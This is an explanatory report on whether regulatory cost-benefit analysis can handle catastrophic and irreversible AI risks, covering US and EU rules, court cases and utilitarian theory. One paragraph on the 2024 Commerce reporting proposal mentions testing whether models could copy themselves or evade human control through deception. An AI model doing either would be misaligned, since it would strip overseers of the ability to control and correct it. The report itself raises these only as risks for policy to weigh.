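# Cost-Benefit Analysis of Catastrophic and Irreversible AI Risks: Can the Consequences Be Enumerated?

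## How regulatory cost-benefit analysis works

Cost-benefit analysis is a way of judging a policy by listing its effects, converting them to money and comparing the totals with a baseline, which is the analyst's account of what would happen without the policy. It descends from Jeremy Bentham's proposal to judge actions by the sum of the pleasures and pains they cause. Governments use it mostly for ordinary rules, such as those on car brakes, power plants or drinking water, where long records show how often people get hurt. Regulators and economists have also begun to apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), where the worst possible effects include the death of most or all of humanity. Whether the method works for such risks depends on what an analyst has to know at each step, and the steps are easiest to follow with a familiar rule.

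### The steps in order

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, tells agencies how to do cost-benefit analysis in a guidance document, Circular A-4. This section follows the order of OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023), which the government has since withdrawn for reasons other than disagreement over the basic steps.

The analyst begins with the baseline, a projection of what would happen without the rule. The rule's effects are the differences between that future and the one with the rule, so an error in the baseline distorts every later estimate. The baseline can differ from present conditions because companies may already be changing what they do, or Congress may have ordered part of the change. *Guidance Is Not Enough* (Robinson 2025), which draws on four decades of experience conducting these analyses, recommends that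 agencies separate the effects of these changes from those of their own decisions.

Next the analyst picks several alternatives, often stricter and looser versions of the same rule, and lists the effects of each. Robinson advises drawing a flowchart from the rule's requirements to the full range of possible impacts before estimating anything. She would count what people must put in to make the rule work as costs, and what comes out, such as fewer illnesses, as benefits. Side effects belong in the same category as whatever they offset, so bad reactions to a medicine reduce its health benefit rather than adding to its costs. The rest of the analysis depends on this step. An effect left off the flowchart counts as zero in the total, and the finished table doesn't show that it is missing.

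The analyst then estimates the size and probability of each listed effect. Where the outcome is uncertain, the analyst multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results to get the expected value. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $50 million, with no loss otherwise, counts as a $50,000 loss.

The analyst then assigns a price to each cost and benefit. Equipment and labour already have market prices. For things that do not, such as clean air and a lower chance of dying, the analyst estimates what people would be willing to pay.

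Money that arrives later counts for less, so the analyst discounts it. If B and C are the benefits and costs in year t, and r is the yearly discount rate, then

Net benefit = Σₜ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

The choice of discount rate, r, has little effect over two or three years, but over long periods it can determine whether benefits exceed costs. A benefit of $1 million thirty years from now is worth about $412,000 today at 3 percent and $131,000 at 7 percent. The same benefit a century from now is worth about $52,000 today at 3 percent and $1,150 at 7 percent.

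Finally, the analyst totals the benefits and costs of each alternative and looks for the one with the largest net benefit. OMB warns agencies against using the ratio of benefits to costs for this. Suppose one version of a rule costs $1 million and brings $10 million in benefits, while a stricter version costs $50 million and brings $100 million. The first has the better ratio, ten to one against two to one, but its net benefit is $41 million smaller.

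In 2023, OMB told agencies to report effects that are hard to price in physical units if possible and in words if not, and to judge whether those effects might change the ranking of the alternatives. It also suggested break-even (or threshold) analysis, which calculates how large a benefit would justify a known cost. OMB cautioned that a total can mislead when it omits important effects, and that no formula will produce a good analysis without professional judgment.

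### A car-safety rule, with numbers

In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for car safety, required all new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking by September 2029. These systems use sensors to detect an imminent crash and apply the brakes if the driver does not. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* contains the agency's figures.

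About 90 percent of the light vehicles made in 2022 already had some form of automatic braking, because twenty manufacturers had promised in 2016 to fit it. The baseline therefore includes the systems carmakers would fit anyway, and NHTSA could credit the rule only with the added benefit of systems that also work at higher speeds and detect pedestrians in the dark. The gap between the two is still wide, because the manufacturers' promise covered speeds only up to about 40 km/h (25 mph), and most deaths and injuries occur above that.

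NHTSA counted annual costs of $282 million for better software in every vehicle and $72 million for a second sensor, a radar, in the 5 percent of vehicles that would otherwise lack the hardware. It expected the rule to prevent 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries a year, and valued each prevented death at $11.6 million. The totals, in millions of 2020 dollars, were as follows.

| | 3% discount rate | 7% discount rate |
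|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 7,610 | 6,180 |
| Costs | 354 | 354 |
| Net benefit | 7,260 | 5,820 |

The cost is the same in both columns because manufacturers pay it when they build the car. The benefits come over the years people drive it, so the higher discount rate cuts them by more than a billion dollars. A rough check supports the conclusion by a wide margin. Preventing 362 deaths, valued at $11.6 million each, is worth $4.2 billion, about twelve times the cost, before discounting and without counting injuries. NHTSA also divided the cost by the number of "equivalent lives" saved, counting each injury as a fraction of a death, and got $550,000 to $680,000 per equivalent life.

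The $11.6 million is the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a population would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. For example, 100,000 people might each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year. If each would pay $116 to eliminate that risk, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one death on average, without knowing whose.

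The figure does not apply to a named person facing certain death. A woman who learns that she will die tomorrow unless she pays would give all she has, which for most people is far less than $11.6 million. There may be no sum she would accept in return for dying tomorrow. Neither answer is 100,000 times $116, because what people will pay or accept is not proportional to the risk once the risk is large. This is not a problem for the braking rule, because 362 deaths a year across the whole American population amount to a risk of about one in a million per person.

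Even so, the list of effects had to be corrected. NHTSA's original proposal assumed that software alone would be enough, and the agency added the cost of radar only after members of the public pointed out that some vehicles would need hardware. Carmakers asked the agency to reconsider in June 2024 and went to court in January 2025, as The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* describes. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. The agency's notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, gives as one reason that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles and so could not sell them. The $354 million covers software and radar, but not the cost of car models being withdrawn from the market. An imperfect list is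 tolerable here because the benefits are about twenty times the costs, so only a very large omission would reverse the result.

### Who requires the analysis, and under which text

The general requirement for cost-benefit analysis comes from presidents rather than Congress. Jimmy Carter ordered the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to oversee agencies' analysis of what their major rules would cost. Ronald Reagan then required a full regulatory impact analysis for every rule with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more (Mondaq, *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math*, 2026). Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993 governs today. Under it, agencies must assess costs and benefits, including those that are hard to quantify, and may adopt a rule only after a reasoned determination that the benefits justify the costs. They should choose the alternative with the greatest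 net benefits unless a statute requires otherwise. OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews these analyses.

Robinson notes that, in practice, many analyses of major rules lack reasonably complete estimates, and some don't quantify the benefits at all. She finds it unclear how much of this is due to missing data and how much to a lack of time, skill or willingness.

OMB issued Circular A-4 in 2003 and published a revision in November 2023, after receiving almost 4,500 public comments on a draft. Joseph Cordes, an economist and one of the draft's eight peer reviewers, compares the two versions in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026). Three of the 2023 changes matter for catastrophic risks.

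The largest change concerned discounting. Under the 2003 text, agencies generally show results at 3 and 7 percent, rates that OMB had taken from market returns. The 2023 draft proposed 1.7 percent, and the final version set 2 percent. At 2 percent, a million dollars a century away is worth about $138,000 today, some 120 times its value at 7 percent. Cordes agreed that 7 percent was too high but thought 1.7 percent was falsely precise and drawn from years when monetary policy had held interest rates down. He preferred 3 percent, with a low case of 2 and a high case of 4 or 5. He also pointed to the British government, which calculates its rate from a formula instead of using market rates. The formula starts with 1.5 percent for impatience and adds expected growth of 2 percent a year multiplied by relative risk aversion, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people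 grow richer. Britain sets relative risk aversion at 1, so the total is 3.5 percent. The American draft also offered a schedule of rates that decline over time, for policies that affect later generations. Cordes objected that the schedule's shape depends heavily on assumptions that were barely justified in the draft.

OMB also changed its guidance on effects on people abroad. The 2003 text centres the analysis on US citizens and residents and has agencies report foreign effects separately. The revision gave agencies more room to count global effects, mainly with climate change in mind. This matters for a harm that could reach everyone, because only about one person in twenty-five lives in the United States. Cordes suggested asking what Americans would pay to benefit foreigners, and treating the full global benefit as an upper bound.

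Third, the revision encouraged agencies to consider distributional weights, which make a dollar count for more when it goes to a poorer person. A traditional analysis counts a dollar the same whoever receives it. Cordes wanted agencies to describe who gains and who loses but leave the weighing to elected officials, because a weighted total combines a rule's efficiency and its fairness in a single number.

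According to the Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025), the net effect of these revisions was to strengthen support for regulation. Opponents of strict regulation disliked them for that reason. The Trump administration rescinded the 2023 circular in January 2025 and returned to the 2003 text. OMB appears to have issued no new version since. In October 2025, OIRA issued a memorandum on speeding up the review of deregulatory actions, which Sidley's *OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs Issues New Guidance* (2025) summarises. The requirement for cost-benefit analysis was still in force in November 2026, when two tax scholars, Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant, argued that tax and transfer rules should be exempt, as Speck's *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (2026) reports.

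### When a benefit loses its price

In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced in its analysis for a rule on gas turbines that it would no longer put a money value on the health benefits of cutting ozone and fine particles (those smaller than 2.5 micrometres) (EPA, 2026). By the agency's own account, these benefits had made up most, if not all, of the monetized benefits of many earlier air rules, so leaving them out can greatly reduce the total.

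EPA cited uncertainty, saying its past practice of giving single figures had created "a false sense of precision". It especially criticized the shortcut of valuing every ton of pollution at a national average, even though the harm from a ton depends on the local weather and how many people live nearby. It also argued that the effects become harder to measure as the air gets cleaner. Until it trusts its models, the agency will report tons of emissions without assigning them a dollar value.

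EPA still calculated industry's costs in dollars. For the turbine rule, it estimated a net saving to industry with a present value of $34 million to $87 million at a 3 percent discount rate, but it described the extra nitrogen oxides from one class of turbine only in words. Richard Revesz, who headed OIRA during the 2023 revision, made this his main criticism in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), arguing that harms are easier to ignore when they are described in words while costs are given in dollars. The sums involved can be large. The Biden-era EPA had estimated that its rule on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for each dollar spent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings* (2026). An EPA spokeswoman replied that the agency can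 decline to price an effect and still consider it.

According to Mondaq, the Clean Air Act does not direct EPA to set these standards by weighing costs against priced health benefits, and a federal appeals court held as early as 1973 that standards of this kind did not require such a calculation. Ceasing to put a price on health benefits therefore does not by itself loosen any limit on pollution.

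But the agency's reasoning is methodologically weak. Joseph Goffman, who ran EPA's air office under Biden, pointed out in Hirji's *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* that the agency could publish a range, as it had done before. EPA gave the turbine rule's savings as a range at two discount rates. A benefit of between one and ten billion dollars is uncertain, but it is not zero. If the agency publishes no figure for it, a reader who looks only at the bottom line will in effect take it as zero.

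### What an analyst can fail to know

EPA uses "uncertainty" for several conditions that cause different problems for the calculation. An analyst faces *risk* when she knows the possible outcomes and has grounds for assigning them probabilities. Rear-end crashes are an example, because NHTSA could draw on nearly 2.2 million police-reported crashes involving light vehicles in 2019 alone.

*Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, means knowing the possible outcomes but having no basis for their probabilities. For example, a new kind of treaty will either hold or collapse, but there may be too few similar treaties to estimate how often each outcome occurs. An analyst can still put a monetary value on both outcomes, but she would have to make up any single probability she used to weight them.

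*Ignorance*, which decision theorists also call unawareness, means not knowing all the possible outcomes. When chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, they had not thought of damage to the ozone layer, so they assigned it no probability, and no one else thought of it until the 1970s. A wider range of estimates does not help in such a case, because analysts cannot estimate an outcome they have not identified. The health effects of fine particles are much closer to risk than to either of the other conditions, since researchers have studied the illnesses for decades and disagree mainly about how large the effects are.

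In this report, a *catastrophe* is an event that kills at least tens of millions of people or does comparable harm. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. A change is *irreversible* if people cannot undo it, or could do so only at a prohibitive cost. A probability distribution has a *fat tail* if extreme outcomes become rarer so slowly that they can dominate the average. American traffic deaths show no sign of a fat tail. Between 2010 and 2020 the yearly total stayed between about 32,500 and 38,800, so an average of past years is a good guide to the next. By contrast, a single war or pandemic can kill more people than all the others in a century combined.

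Advanced AI makes almost every step of the analysis difficult. The baseline depends on what rival companies and countries would build if one of them held back. Nobody can show that the list of outcomes is complete, and the worst outcomes have no historical record from which to estimate a probability. The value of a statistical life is based on small risks to individuals, and it is unclear how to extend it to the death of everyone at once. Discounting can shrink the losses of later generations to almost nothing. If one possible outcome is bad enough, it may determine the total regardless of the other costs and benefits.

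## What official analyses of AI rules have counted

Officials in Brussels and Washington faced these difficulties when they assessed rules for AI in 2021 and 2024. Both times, they quantified the compliance work but described the safety benefits only in words.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU law, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its *Impact Assessment* (2021) compares five options, from a voluntary label to binding requirements for every AI system. The Commission preferred binding requirements for "high-risk" systems only, such as recruitment software, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. Before publishing the assessment, it sent a draft to its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of such documents. The Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) reproduces the draft's summary of benefits and costs.

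| Effect of the preferred option | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights | Not quantifiable |
| More beneficial applications | Not quantifiable |
| Higher trust and legal certainty | Not directly quantifiable |
| Higher uptake of AI | Not directly quantifiable |
| Meeting the requirements, one-off | €6,000–7,000 per application |
| Meeting the requirements, recurring | €5,000–8,000 per application |
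| Verifying compliance | €3,000–7,500 per application |
| Auditing the quality-management system | €1,000–2,000 per day |
| Supervisory authorities | 1–25 full-time staff per member state, 5 at EU level |

The Commission used "not quantifiable" for effects it considered impossible to calculate, such as the economic value of avoiding violations of fundamental rights. It used "not directly quantifiable" for effects that someone could in theory calculate with far more data or many assumptions. It classed physical safety as "not quantifiable", in the same row as rights, for which no market or accident record exists. NHTSA did price deaths and injuries for its braking rule, but it had millions of crash reports to work from.

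The cost figures come from a standard method that multiplies the hours a task takes by an hourly wage. For one average system, the European Commission put the data requirements at €2,763, documentation at €4,390 and the provision of information at €3,627, or about €10,800 in all. It assumed that companies would do roughly a third of this work anyway, which left €6,000 to €7,000. It divided this remainder by an assumed development cost of €170,000 and reported the result as 4 to 5 percent, although it is nearer 3.5 to 4. The Commission's percentage gives a cost of about €3 billion if European AI investment reaches €65 billion in 2025, a high forecast, and every system has to comply. The Commission expected only 5 to 15 percent of systems to count as high-risk, so its total was €100 million to €500 million, plus about €100 million for outside checks.

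The baseline leaves out laws that individual countries might pass themselves, which makes the Act look more expensive than it would if they were included. The Commission thought such laws likely and warned that conflicting national rules could cost companies at least as much as the Act.

One large benefit has a monetary estimate, but only in a footnote. The European Parliament's research service had estimated that a common EU framework on the ethics of AI could add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030, compared with separate national rules. That figure measures the gain from uniform law and does not include the benefit of avoided accidents. The Commission wrote about reducing death, injury and material damage, and about software that manages critical utilities, but it did not estimate how many accidents the Act would prevent. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment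 Report* (2021) gives the range of €100 million to €500 million after stating that, for citizens, the preferred option "will mitigate risks to their safety and fundamental rights".

For some rights, the Commission did not intend to decide by adding up costs and benefits. Suppose a recruitment program is profitable only if its maker doesn't have to stop it from discriminating against women. The Commission wrote that in such a case the right to equal treatment prevails over the lost business. That is a legal priority, so it doesn't depend on how large the benefits are.

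The European Commission's Scrutiny Board rejected the first draft after a meeting in December 2020. It asked for a more complete set of options, reasons for choosing the four banned practices, and a clearer account of the costs, especially for small companies. It approved the revised draft in its second opinion but still found the cost figures poorly justified. The Board did not ask for a figure on the safety benefits in either opinion.

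The Center for Data Innovation's *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) estimated far higher costs than the official analysis did. According to Tech Monitor, the think tank expected compliance to cost more than €10 billion a year by 2025 and European AI investment to fall by 20 percent. Most of the gap between the two estimates depends on how many systems the Act covers. The supporting study that the Commission ordered put compliance at 17 percent of AI investment costs, as DataGuidance's *EU* reports, and 17 percent of €65 billion is about €11 billion. If only a tenth of systems are high-risk, as the study assumed, the figure drops to €1.1 billion. CEPS (2021), the Brussels research institute that co-wrote the study, objected that the critics seemed to have applied the study's upper bound to all AI systems.

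They also disagreed about quality-management systems, which cost hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Ben Mueller said he had counted them in his rival estimate. Commission staff replied that this would be misleading because most companies making AI already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), so this dispute was again about the baseline. The Center for Data Innovation left out costs it considered unquantifiable, such as a slower digitisation of the economy. Each side omitted effects that would have helped its own case, and they argued over the ones that were easy to price. This seems to be common. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* notes that most attempts to assess AI regulation concentrate on compliance costs, which leaves out effects on consumers' trust and the impact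 of banning certain systems.

The Commission's figures do not cover the part of the Act most concerned with catastrophe, the separate duties for general-purpose models. These duties were not in the Commission's 2021 proposal. The European Parliament and the member states added them before adopting the Act in 2024.

### Reports on the largest American models

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies report to it every quarter if they were training or planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or were acquiring a computing cluster above a set size. The notice in the Federal Register (2024) has one estimate of the burden, 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, and no dollar figure for costs or benefits. The department thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Even at $200 an hour, the reports would cost these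 companies a total of $1 million a year.

The law behind the proposal shaped the list of benefits. President Biden had ordered the reports under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information to ensure industry can support national defence, so the department argued that military suppliers would need reliable and secure models. It also wanted companies' test results on whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, helped people find and exploit software flaws, or could copy itself. Its definition of the models covered mentions evading human control through deception. These are catastrophic dangers, but the department gave no probability or estimated loss for any of them.

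The value of the reports would have been hard to estimate in dollars. A report does not prevent an attack by itself, so its value depends on what officials learn from it and what they do next. Biden's order also dictated much of what companies had to report, so an estimate could have changed little of the rule. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

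Neither the Commission nor the Commerce Department, then, priced a catastrophe. They did not price ordinary accidents either.

### Why nobody has to analyse inaction

The legal scholar Michael Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, argues that the main obstacle in the United States is procedural, because OIRA reviews only the rules that agencies bring to it. If no agency proposes a rule, nobody calculates the cost of inaction, and Livermore believes inaction contributes far more to catastrophic risks than badly chosen rules do. He accepts that the methods also have faults. For example, discounting shrinks distant losses, and adding up the value of every living person's statistical life leaves out the people whom extinction would prevent from being born. But he thinks better methods would change little while OIRA's review remains limited in this way.

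Courts can order an agency to act if it has unlawfully delayed, but they rarely do because plaintiffs must prove so much.

The gap would not matter if agencies regulated as much as they could, because review would then only need to remove the rules that cost too much. Some economists expect agencies to behave this way because they think agency heads want bigger budgets and more power. Livermore answers that an agency head's pay doesn't rise with the budget, and that a major rule takes years of work that a court may undo. He also gives reasons why catastrophes in particular are neglected. No agency had taken the lead on advanced AI when he wrote. Most of the people at risk live abroad or have not been born, so they can't vote. Politicians plan for a decade at most, and a one-in-a-million yearly risk of an asteroid strike is negligible over that period but adds up to about 5 percent over 50,000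 years.

He proposes that the president order a government-wide review of catastrophic risks, led by OIRA with extra staff. OIRA would take public comments and look for measures whose benefits exceed their costs, including research funding and new legislation. It has prompted agencies in similar ways before. Under George W. Bush, it sent agencies a dozen public letters asking them to act, one of which helped bring about trans fat labelling on food. Under Barack Obama, it had agencies re-examine their old rules, and the agencies found several hundred changes that were expected to save billions of dollars.

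The Commerce proposal fits Livermore's account well. It began with a presidential order, and when a new president cancelled the order, no one had to estimate what the missing reports would have been worth. The AI Act fits less well, because the Commission took the initiative itself and compared its options with a baseline, though it still put no monetary value on safety. An OIRA-led review could put AI on the agenda, but its staff would also lack a monetary value for safety. Livermore asserts that the government could already take steps against AI risk that would pass a cost-benefit test using present methods, but he doesn't provide the calculation.

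### Where a rule could fail

Judging by earlier American rules, cost-benefit analysis alone would seldom block a rule on the most advanced AI models. Some supporters of AI regulation fear that it would, since the costs of such a rule are easy to price and the benefits are not. A rule could fail in the agency that writes it, during OIRA's review, or in court, and other agencies and lobbyists can use a weak analysis against it at any point.

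Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock reviewed the evidence in 2008 and concluded that economic analysis had had little effect on what agencies did. Officials often write the analysis after they have settled on the rule. Caroline Cecot and Hahn later examined 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018. Only 37 had figures for at least some costs and some benefits, so an AI rule with unpriced benefits would not be unusual.

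Agencies withdraw about 6 percent of the rules they submit to OIRA, and the office formally returns fewer than 1 percent, according to Susan Dudley, its former head. A rule that the president wants will usually get through. The more likely danger is that OIRA presses for a weaker version. Narrow technical rules with detailed analyses are more exposed to this, because reviewers can use the figures in those analyses to argue for a looser standard, which they can't do with a few pages of general description.

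Presidents can also change the test. In Trump's first term, as Livermore recounts, agencies could add no net costs and had to rescind two rules for each new one, and a January 2025 order raised the number to ten. Such limits count costs but not benefits, so a rule that prevented a disaster would count only as an expense.

A typical administration loses about 30 percent of court challenges to its rules. Most of these cases concern procedure or legal authority. Judges can also strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency gives no reasonable explanation for the choices in its analysis, but they usually accept an explanation even if experts would dispute it.

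In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court threw out a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that would have made companies include shareholders' own board candidates in their voting materials. The court found that the agency had neither adequately estimated certain costs nor explained why it could not. Congress had specifically told the agency to consider efficiency, competition and capital formation.

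In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that EPA had acted unreasonably when it decided to regulate mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants without considering cost. EPA had estimated that the regulation would cost $9.6 billion a year and that the benefits of cutting those pollutants, where it could put them in dollars, would be $4 million to $6 million a year. It expected tens of billions of dollars more in benefits because the regulation would also reduce fine particles, but the Court did not decide whether those benefits counted. The Court also did not require a formal analysis that put a money value on every effect.

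A third case is closer to the Commerce proposal. In 2013 the court that had decided *Business Roundtable* upheld a rule under which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission would collect data to help prevent financial crises. The agency had not quantified that benefit, and the court wrote that "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". Cass Sunstein, another former head of OIRA, thinks that even a $600 million rule against financial crises should survive without a figure for its benefits, though he would advise the agency to add a break-even analysis.

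A rule on AI developers is probably more vulnerable to a challenge to its legal authority. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, and Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950.

### The case for counting costs first

James Broughel, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, worries in *Rules for Robots* that governments will regulate AI out of fear before they understand the problem. He borrows the phrase "Ready! Fire! Aim!" from a former head of the EPA to describe proposals such as a federal AI agency, licences for advanced models and an international body like the one for atomic energy. He argues that their advocates gave few details of the harm they wanted to prevent or of how the measures would prevent it. He also argues that licensing tends to shut out small firms and open-source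 developers, and that hasty rules could put the United States behind in the race to develop advanced AI.

Broughel wants regulators and legislators to demonstrate that a problem exists, define the outcome they want, list alternative solutions and then rank them. The alternatives should include doing nothing, relying on existing law and removing rules that cause the problem.

Some of his criticism applies to the official analyses. Neither the Commission nor the Commerce Department forecast how much harm its rule would prevent, so nobody can later compare the result with a forecast. The Scrutiny Board's rejection of the first AI Act draft also supports him, because the Commission then made what the Board called substantial changes, including a clearer account of the options.

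Broughel's standard of proof is harder to accept for catastrophes. He wants evidence, beyond a few anecdotes, that a problem is severe or systemic. That works for his example of face recognition that misidentifies people of one race more often than others, because auditors can count the errors and trace them to the training data. They can't do this for a catastrophe that has never happened. Broughel would give existential risks priority once someone shows that the danger is large enough. Until then his baseline is no action, and under the procedure Livermore describes, nobody has to examine that baseline unless an agency has already proposed a rule.

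## The utilitarian sum and the objections to it

Broughel and Livermore disagree about who should bear the burden of proof, but both assume that an analyst can, in principle, add up a policy's good and bad effects and compare the totals. Philosophers have argued about that assumption since Bentham published a method for doing this in 1789.

### Bentham's procedure

Bentham thought legislators should aim at pleasure and the avoidance of pain, so they needed a way to measure both. He gives one in chapter 4 of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. For a single person, the value of a pleasure or pain depends on how intense it is, how long it lasts, how certain it is and how soon it will come. To judge the act that produces it, Bentham adds two more circumstances. *Fecundity* is the chance that more sensations of the same kind will follow, and *purity* is the chance that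 sensations of the opposite kind will not. The pleasure of heavy drinking is low in purity because a hangover is likely to follow. The seventh circumstance, *extent*, is the number of people the act affects.

The calculation begins with the person who seems most directly affected. The legislator values each pleasure and pain that the act produces at first, then each one that follows later, and subtracts the pains from the pleasures. He repeats this for everyone else whose interests are at stake. Finally, he adds up the balances of the people who gain and, separately, those of the people who lose, and compares the two sums.

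Suppose a town is considering closing a foul-smelling tannery. In invented units, each of ten neighbours gains 8 from cleaner air and loses 1 because leather costs more, a net gain of 7. Each of three tannery workers gains 1 from the air and loses 10 in wages, a net loss of 9. The total is 70 − 27 = +43, so the town should close the tannery.

Bentham's list already contains much of modern cost-benefit analysis. Certainty became the probability of each outcome, nearness became the discount rate, and the later pleasures and pains became the side effects on Robinson's flowchart. But Bentham had no unit of measurement. He defended his method by pointing out that people already reason this way about property, since land is worth more to a buyer who will hold it longer, get it sooner and be more certain of having it. But he admitted that buyers never consider intensity, the first item on his list,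 because the intensity of the pleasures land brings depends on what each owner does with it.

Bentham wanted legislators to keep the whole process in view, though he did not expect anyone to go through it before every moral judgment or law. He thought their reasoning would be more exact the closer it came to the full process. Later critics doubted that anyone could come close. John Maynard Keynes thought many future events had no calculable probability, and Friedrich Hayek thought the sum required knowledge nobody has.

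### From pleasure to money

Economists at first adopted Bentham's measure unchanged. In *The theory of political economy*, William Stanley Jevons began his chapter on pleasure and pain with Bentham's criteria of intensity, duration, certainty and nearness, and wrote that "we must undoubtedly accept" what Bentham had said about them. Twentieth-century economists kept the word "utility" but, as James Bailey (1997) describes in *Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice*, redefined it in terms of people's choices rather than pleasure, and stopped asking whether someone who gets more of what she chooses feels any better.

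If a neighbour prefers the tannery closed and a worker prefers it open, their rankings can't be added up, because they don't show whose preference is stronger. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins persuaded many economists that they had no scientific way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. That left them with the Pareto criterion, under which a change is an improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Bailey notes that the criterion ranks neither state above the other when some people gain and others lose. Almost every regulation has losers, so the criterion would approve almost none.

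In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way round this. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, a change is an improvement if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still be better off. Suppose each of the ten neighbours would pay $700 to have the tannery closed, and each of the three workers would accept $900 for losing the job. Closing the tannery is worth $7,000 to the neighbours, who could pay the workers $2,700 and still be $4,300 better off, so it passes the test. A cost-benefit analysis would report the same $4,300 as the net benefit, which is why economists often describe the analysis as an application of the test.

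The neighbours don't have to pay anything, however, so the closure counts as an improvement even if the workers lose their jobs and receive nothing. Defenders answer that a government makes thousands of decisions, so people who lose from one will gain from others, and if the same people keep losing, the government can help them through taxes and benefits.

### When the losers are dead

That answer assumes that the losers will be alive for the next decision. Take again the 100,000 people who each value a 1-in-100,000 risk of death at $116. A project that exposes them to that risk and gives each of them $200 passes with a net benefit of $8.4 million. Suppose it is certain that exactly one of them will die. If the analyst learned her name, the same project with the same number of deaths would fail, because there may be no sum she would accept.

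The philosopher John Broome similarly argued in 1978 that not knowing who will die is a poor reason to put a finite price on a death that everyone knows will happen. The usual reply is that each of the 100,000 people has good reason to accept the risk beforehand, just as people accept a small risk of a fatal crash when they drive to a cheaper shop. This is a good reply when the risk is small and the people who bear it also get the benefit.

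It works less well for large risks, because the result depends on which question the analyst asks. A profitable enough project could pass if she asks what people would pay to avoid certain death, but none could if she asks what they would accept in return for dying. Human extinction would also kill the people who gain from the project. An analyst can still ask people beforehand what they would pay for a lower risk, but after extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, or to make later decisions that might offset the loss.

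### Adding gains and losses across people

Even if everyone survives, the utilitarian sum treats a loss to one person as cancelled by a gain to another. Philosophers call the objection to this the separateness of persons. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that utilitarians choose for a whole society in a way that makes sense only for one person. Someone who has a tooth drilled today to avoid toothache next month bears the pain and gets the benefit, but when a town closes a polluting tannery, the workers bear the loss and the neighbours get the clean air. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that society is not a larger being that accepts a sacrifice for its own good. He held that there are only different people with their own lives, and that using one of them for the benefit of others ignores this.

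Bailey traces the problem to a principle he calls distributive indifference. He imagines two people: Lucky, whose life is good, and Unlucky, whose life is poor. The government can give a large gain to Lucky or a small one to Unlucky. A utilitarian chooses the large gain for Lucky, because only the size of the gain matters.

The best reply is that refusing to add up gains and losses does not prevent the losses. If the town keeps the tannery open to protect three workers, ten neighbours go on breathing foul air, and they are separate people too. A rule that forbade every uncompensated loss would also forbid most laws. The critics also have to compare people's lives. As Bailey points out, Rawls would have society make the worst-off as well off as possible, which requires comparing people's lives to identify the worst-off. The objection is therefore stronger against giving every gain and loss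 the same weight than against comparison itself. The distributional weights in the 2023 circular would partly address it by giving Unlucky's gains more weight.

Weights would not satisfy Nozick, who wanted rights that no total could override. In Bailey's account, a consequentialist who treats murder as far worse than accidental death still has to allow one murder if it would prevent several others. Advanced AI makes the problem of consent more serious, because a company's owners and customers might gain from a powerful model while people who never use it share the risk that it kills them. The reply about driving to the cheaper shop doesn't apply to these people, who neither chose the risk nor received anything for it.

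### Goods without a price

Some critics object to adding up consequences in money. Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), argues that people value things in different ways, such as using a hammer, respecting a colleague or loving a child, and that a price expresses only the first. She also doubts that wages for dangerous work show what workers think their lives are worth, because a parent may take such a job simply to feed a family.

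Martha Nussbaum argues in "The Costs of Tragedy" (2000) that an analysis can pick the best option and still leave something out. She distinguishes the question of what to do from the question of whether any available option is free of serious wrong. In Sophocles' *Antigone*, the heroine must either disobey the law or leave her brother unburied. A calculation might show which choice is less bad, but it would record the duty she violates as just one more cost. Nussbaum thinks people who notice that every option violates someone's basic entitlements will ask how they got into that position and change their institutions so that it doesn't happen again. A government choosing between a dangerous AI race and falling behind a rival might also ask how it came to face that choice.

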